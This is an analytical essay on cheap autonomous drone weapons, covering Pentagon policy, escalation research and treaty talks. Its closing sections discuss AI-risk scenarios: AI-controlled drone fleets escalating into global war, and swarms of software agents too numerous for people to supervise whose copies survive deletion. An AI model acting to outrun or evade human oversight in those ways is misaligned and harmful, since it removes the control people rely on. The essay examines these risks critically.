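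According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation aids were routine in Ukraine by 2026. They don't by themselves make a weapon autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, since software can flag a possible tank and leave the decision to the pilot. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, went somewhat further. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the quadcopters could then adjust their course after losing the signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact.

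The evidence that weapons have chosen targets entirely by themselves is weaker. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without a link to an operator. Ukraine's intelligence services have examined more Russian drones than anyone else outside Russia, but they have an interest in making the threat look serious. Even if the V2U can choose a target, that doesn't prove it has done so in battle.

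CSIS gives two different answers on whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. It says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" (a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike) and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements could be true if Russia uses drones that are meant to find their own targets but don't yet do the whole job reliably.

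The older case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces used against convoys and retreating fighters, according to a 2021 United Nations report. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked without a data link and was therefore fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes. Neither case shows that having many drones led anyone to let them choose their own targets. The V2U's apparent advantage is that it can operate where jamming has cut the radio link, which would be useful to an army however many drones it had.

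### Ways to keep a person in control

Armies can beat jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 Russian and then Ukrainian units have flown large numbers of FPVs that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jammers cannot interrupt this link. The spool leaves less weight for explosives, the cable can snag or break, and its range is commonly 10 to 20 kilometres. Fibre-optic drones also don't ease the shortage of operators, because each one still needs a pilot until it hits something.

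Ukraine has shown that an army can find many drone pilots, and people still pick the targets for nearly all the drones Ukraine uses. The Pentagon is also planning for more operators. Vincent reports that the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command was due to give the services direction on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026. A shortage of operators would be a bigger problem for a country with fewer soldiers to spare, or one that loses many of its drone crews.

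Guidance hardware can also cost more than the drone that carries it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the software company Auterion would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. Adding one to a $500 drone brings the price to $2,000. At Bondar's success rates, each hit would then cost about $2,500 to $2,900, compared with $2,500 to $5,000 without the kit. At Watling and Reynolds's rates, the unguided drone costs the same or less per hit. At that price, the main saving may be in crews, because a unit flies nearly seven missions per hit at a 15 per cent success rate and fewer than one and a half at 75 per cent.

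Choosing a target is harder for software than following one. The software has to distinguish a working tank from a wreck, a decoy or a tractor, often through smoke and with a cheap camera, while the enemy tries to fool it. If it picks the wrong object 2 per cent of the time, 1,000 drones will attack about 20 wrong objects. If those are decoys, the attacker loses only some cheap drones, but they could also be ambulances or the attacker's own vehicles.

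The pressure towards autonomy is well established for flight and terminal guidance, where armies already use it and the benefits are obvious. It is also well established for defence against fast attacks, but there it comes from the speed of the attacks, and armies have automated such defences for a long time. For attacking drones that choose their own targets, the pressure is plausible but unproved, and it comes more from jamming than from numbers. This pressure may be stronger for the United States than the war in Ukraine suggests. A 20-kilometre control cable is too short to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a drone hunting ships there may have to search for them after losing its link.

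The growing number of drones has so far had a clearer effect on the software that coordinates them and their crews. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and CSIS argues that the force would be unmanageable without Delta, a battlefield management system that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. Delta now shows units where friendly drones are flying, helps them tell friend from foe and streams video with AI analysis. People still decide what to attack. But if software like this begins to match targets with drones, a commander who spends 30 seconds approving each match may have little control over the choice of targets. CSIS therefore wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include command software that selects targets, as well as the drones that strike them.

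### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks approved the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), seven months before she announced Replicator. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits.

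The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate", and in 2016 the American delegation told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A person doesn't have to approve each shot, because a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where and when to send a weapon and what it may attack.

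Developers must test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development begins and before they reach the troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

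The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially and go beyond what the officials approved. This rule suits a missile that changes every few years much better than a cheap drone whose makers rewrite its software whenever the enemy finds a new way to jam it.

The exemptions cover much of what the three pressures favour. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review, and the directive expressly counts terminal guidance as semi-autonomous. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases by intercepting incoming weapons in a time-critical or saturation attack are also exempt. So are supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without physical force. The deputy secretary can waive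 the review for any other weapon in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones and probably fibre-optic FPVs.

An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for each tank, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

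Most of the known Replicator systems probably avoided the senior review. The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft such as the Ghost-X. The Switchblade 600 can keep pursuing a target after losing its link, but only one that its operator has picked, so it is semi-autonomous and exempt. The Altius-600 is harder to classify. According to Just Security, it can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as needing only an operator who can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the military intends to use the Altius only with an operator making that decision, it is also exempt from the review, even though the same hardware could operate with more autonomy.

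The Pentagon hasn't confirmed any of this. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on how the process applied to any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Just Security reads the policy to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. But the directive would allow them if the senior officials approved.

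### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", though it requires that AI systems be reliable and controllable. In February the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other things.

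Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the haste in a letter to Hegseth a week later. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by withdrawing American access to bases and airspace. An enemy who knew this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone assigned to preventing civilian harm. Gallego had no draft to criticise, so he was objecting to what a 90-day rewrite might remove. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

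Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though a defence official told NOTUS that the military was "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive maintained this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text doesn't use it either. The official may have described current practice accurately, but the Pentagon can change that practice without violating the directive.

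The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. On 13 August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. That remains the latest version whose contents are known.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence policy bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also make the existing review process a legal requirement, set up a record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against an adaptive enemy,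 though the Pentagon has proposed this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft also explains human judgement in more detail than the directive does. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something fails, and the weapon must record how it selected its targets. These requirements would be hardest to meet for a drone that keeps searching for targets after losing its link, which is the kind of weapon that jamming most encourages. Its operator could set a time limit or a boundary before launch, but could not call it back once the link was lost. The full Senate had not taken up the bill when NOTUS reported on it in June.

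## Do cheap autonomous weapons make war or mass killing more likely?

Uncrewed weapons could raise or lower the risk of war. Leaders who risk no crew may send forces into disputes they would otherwise have left alone, which leads to more clashes. But a government that has lost only a machine can more easily decide not to retaliate.

Suppose two rivals have ten clashes in a decade, each with a 2 per cent chance of turning into a war. The chance of at least one war is about 18 per cent. If drones cut the chance per clash to 0.5 per cent, they would make war more likely overall only if they also raised the number of clashes above 40. Researchers know much more about how people respond to losing a drone than about how many extra clashes drones cause.

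### When a country loses a drone

In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at a regional air operations centre. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over an American ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read the same story, except that it was a crewed MC-12 and its four crew members had died.

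None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, and all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three without drones was one in 35. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. They still took the loss seriously. Three of the four worried about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia did it again.

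The crewed aircraft differed from the drone in two ways: it had a crew, and losing it meant losing four people. Lin-Greenberg separated these differences in a survey of 158 US military officers. Some read about a lost drone and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They then chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of the drone, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived.

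All the officers in the survey were American. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. Russia has done so at least once. It publicly ignored Turkey's shooting down of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later.

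A real American test came in June 2019, five months after the Military Times article, when Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying the likely Iranian deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He said a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. That is probably too confident, since Trump may have had other reasons to avoid a wider war, but his explanation matches what the drone teams said.

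An Iranian commander said afterwards that his forces could have hit a crewed American aircraft nearby but chose the drone. This suggests that restraint has a drawback, and in another wargame Lin-Greenberg found that people may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect no retaliation.

The restraint also covers only the loss of a drone, not the damage a drone does. After a one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22 in January 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Lin-Greenberg's Predator was unarmed and only monitoring a border, whereas many attritable weapons are built to attack.

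Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Earlier surveys found that American officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that people who read that a mission uses drones may also assume that it is smaller or more likely to succeed, so their support may not come from the absence of a crew. CNA, an American research organisation, by contrast expects automated systems to make escalation more likely, though The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems*, which cites CNA's report, describes its case as largely conceptual. No experiment can settle whether the extra clashes outweigh the lower risk of escalation, because that depends on how often real leaders send drones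 where they would not have sent people.

### Thousands of drones without approval

Lin-Greenberg's teams lost one drone and had half an hour to think. A country with thousands of drones should find each loss even easier to ignore. He expects countries with small fleets to lose patience sooner, but warns that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response once they interfere with military operations. The loss of dozens of MQ-9s over Iran doesn't test this, because the United States and Iran were already at war.

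Letting the drones choose targets adds different risks. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, in which a state does something it never intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without knowing that it has crossed the enemy's red line. A software fault that sent autonomous drones across a border could cause accidental escalation. Escalation could be inadvertent if the drones, working as intended, destroyed a radar that their commander thought was only part of an air defence system, when the enemy also relied on it for warning of a nuclear attack.

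A software fault does more harm when there are many drones, because they probably all run the same software. If the program misidentifies a particular kind of bus as a missile launcher, every drone that detects one will make the same mistake, whereas a tired pilot attacks one wrong target.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) compares the danger to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before people can intervene. If one side's swarms attack without human approval, the other side will feel pressure to automate its defences, and the two sets of software could turn an incident into a battle. The comparison exaggerates the speed, because a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 60 kilometres, which leaves people some time to intervene. It also understates the danger in one respect,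 because a strike cannot be undone the way an exchange can cancel trades after a crash.

The risk of escalation also depends heavily on what the software is allowed to hit. The other side can overlook drones shot down by an automatic defence, but a defence that automatically bombs the launch site kills the crew. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, all three teams that had lost people wanted to strike back.

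Horowitz and his co-authors worry that autonomous systems could help one country find another's nuclear-armed mobile missiles or follow its submarines. A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate may rely more on nuclear threats, or automate its own nuclear forces in risky ways. They also expect that well-designed automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time to decide. In the clearest recent case, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia responded with conventional attacks. The two countries had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than three years, so the case is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react in peacetime.

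### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons with comparable destructive effects. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of unconventional weapons, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that some swarms qualify, but only armed ones that choose their own targets. Adding drones increases the harm such a swarm can do, and no person checks whether each target is a soldier or a civilian.

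Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his argument on how many people it takes to carry out a mass killing. With rifles or piloted drones, the number of people needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of victims. By some estimates, hundreds of thousands of people took part in Rwanda's genocide in 1994. If weapons can find their own victims, a few people can launch as many weapons as they can afford. A few people can also kill a city's population with a nuclear bomb, but very few governments have one, and it destroys the city too. Russell expects autonomous weapons to be cheap and selective, so that an attacker could kill one kind of person and leave everyone else and the city itself unharmed.

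The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, made this argument into a short film with Russell in 2017. In "Slaughterbots", a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills him. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against politicians and students. At the end, Russell warns that the technology is close and says there is still time to stop it.

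Paul Scharre, who had made the case for swarms in 2014, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He accepted that terrorists might build a few autonomous drones, but he thought the film's mass attacks depended on several unlikely assumptions. Governments would have to mass-produce tiny drones for killing people, fail to develop defences and let the weapons reach terrorists, who would have to coordinate a huge attack. Russell and three co-authors, among them Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, responded in January 2018. They argued that an arms race would lead to mass production unless a treaty prevented it, that governments could not rely on defences and that weapons made in large numbers tend to spread. The film was meant to get governments to act before this happened.

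Events have favoured Russell's side on production. Ukraine uses millions of drones a year, and China has ordered a million one-way attack drones. These are mostly larger and simpler than the film's drones, and they don't hunt people by their faces, but the factories that Scharre doubted anyone would build now exist for similar machines.

Scharre was closer to the truth about autonomy and terrorism. Small Wars Journal describes the event in the Ukraine war that most resembles the film. In about mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human approval. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Armed groups, most obviously the Houthis, have also obtained drones, but largely through a friendly government. In October 2023, drones killed at least 89 people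 at a military graduation in Homs, Syria, according to the country's health ministry. Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack, which was on a far smaller scale than the film depicts.

Jamming, nets, guns and interceptors stop many drones, as Scharre expected, but they protect soldiers and important sites much better than civilians going about their daily lives. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on screen and killed them anyway. Human control still limited the killing in the way Russell describes, because every attack took up a pilot's time.

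Better software could remove that limit, but an attacker would still need a very large number of drones. Ukrainian FPVs succeed 20 to 40 per cent of the time. At those rates, killing 100,000 people would take 250,000 to 500,000 drones even if every hit killed someone, as many as are used in Ukraine in 25 to 50 days. Undefended civilians would be easier to hit than soldiers, so fewer might be needed. A small terrorist group could hardly manage this, but a government could, especially against a population without air defences. Scharre's rebuttal is therefore much less convincing for an attack by a government than for one by the film's anonymous attackers.

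### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. More than 100 states wanted a new law at the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

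Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). On 21 November, after an all-night session, the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. Talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement".

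States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The treaty would not bind Russia or any other country that stayed out, but it might make autonomous weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

Any treaty limiting autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell by looking at a quadcopter whether it will wait for an operator's decision before attacking. The same hardware can run either kind of program, and an army can change the program after the inspectors leave. Many of the parts are also sold for civilian drones. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest processors. Rules that track large purchases of advanced chips would miss these models.

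Investigators would also have trouble after an attack. According to Small Wars Journal, an autonomous weapon may leave no operator logs or video. The lack of a radio link at the moment of a strike would not prove that a drone was fully autonomous, because it may have been using only terminal guidance. The reported test near Chasiv Yar became public only about two years later.

Large-scale production is easier to see, and Russell worries most about scale. A treaty could limit the manufacture and sale of small weapons designed to hunt people, but a factory making hundreds of thousands of legal, operator-guided drones would also be making most of what an illegal swarm needs.

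### Cheap weapons in arguments about AI risk

Some writers on AI risk use these weapons as an example of a danger that doesn't require superintelligent machines. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. They still expect more wars, because leaders lose fewer of their own soldiers and so attacking does them less political damage. Better software adds to the problem by letting machines replace more soldiers. Weak countries that can't deter an invader by killing its troops on the battlefield may turn to terrorism instead.

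This fits Lin-Greenberg's view that drones make clashes more frequent. It fits less well with his evidence on escalation, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues think small conflicts between major powers could grow into larger ones. They propose that armies keep a significant human presence on the battlefield. That would keep war politically risky for governments, but only by exposing soldiers to danger that machines could spare them, and few governments would agree to it.

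Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made a similar argument about the cost of war in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), and compared automated retaliation to a flash crash. They added that each country may hand more decisions to AI for fear of falling behind, even if all of them would prefer to keep people in charge. The race between Ukraine and Russia in jamming and guidance largely fits this argument, although people still pick the targets for nearly all of Ukraine's drones.

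*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could kill all or almost all humans, without claiming that any is inevitable. In one scenario, AI systems control fleets of tens of millions of drones along hostile borders. Political leaders write "red lines" into the software to show toughness. Each violation triggers an automatic attack that crosses another line, and backing down looks weak, so the fighting grows into a global war.

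The early steps resemble risks that Horowitz and his co-authors take seriously. The evidence about drones makes the last step much harder to believe. Critch and Tsimerman don't say which weapons kill almost everyone, and short-range drones could not do it. The machines in their scenario can keep fighting as people die out, which requires somebody or something to keep making parts and supplying power. Critch and Tsimerman account for this by assuming that mining, manufacturing and farming have already become much more automated. The danger in their scenario therefore comes as much from an automated economy as from cheap weapons.

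Gupta and Reddie apply the cost-exchange ratio to AI policy. They object to rules that use training compute to measure how dangerous an AI system is, because a small program that guides a cheap drone can matter more in a war than a huge language model. Their definition of weaponisation covers both intent and capability. An AI system qualifies if someone uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it is immediately capable of either. They use exchange ratios as their strategic argument for this definition, but at one point they apply a different test, calling the ability to shift the economics of conflict the defining characteristic of a weapon. Software that helps a $5,000 interceptor find a $50,000 drone would easily meet that test, yet it mainly protects people. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to which models a government should restrict, even though it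 shows why small models matter to armies.

Comparing drone swarms with large numbers of AI software agents goes beyond what these writers argue, but the comparison partly holds. Extra copies of a program are cheap, and as with drones, there can be too many for people to supervise. If each check takes 30 seconds, a thousand agents that each make one important decision a minute would need 500 reviewers. A flaw in the program would also appear in every copy.

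Drones need factories, fuel and transport. A shortage of motors and batteries can delay a drone programme for months, and an enemy can bomb the factory or shoot down the fleet. Copying software takes almost no time, and deleting one copy leaves the others running. The copies still need chips and electricity, but their owner can rent these and put them to a new use within minutes. The physical limits on drones have so far kept swarms from killing on a massive scale, but they would do little to slow an attack carried out entirely by software.
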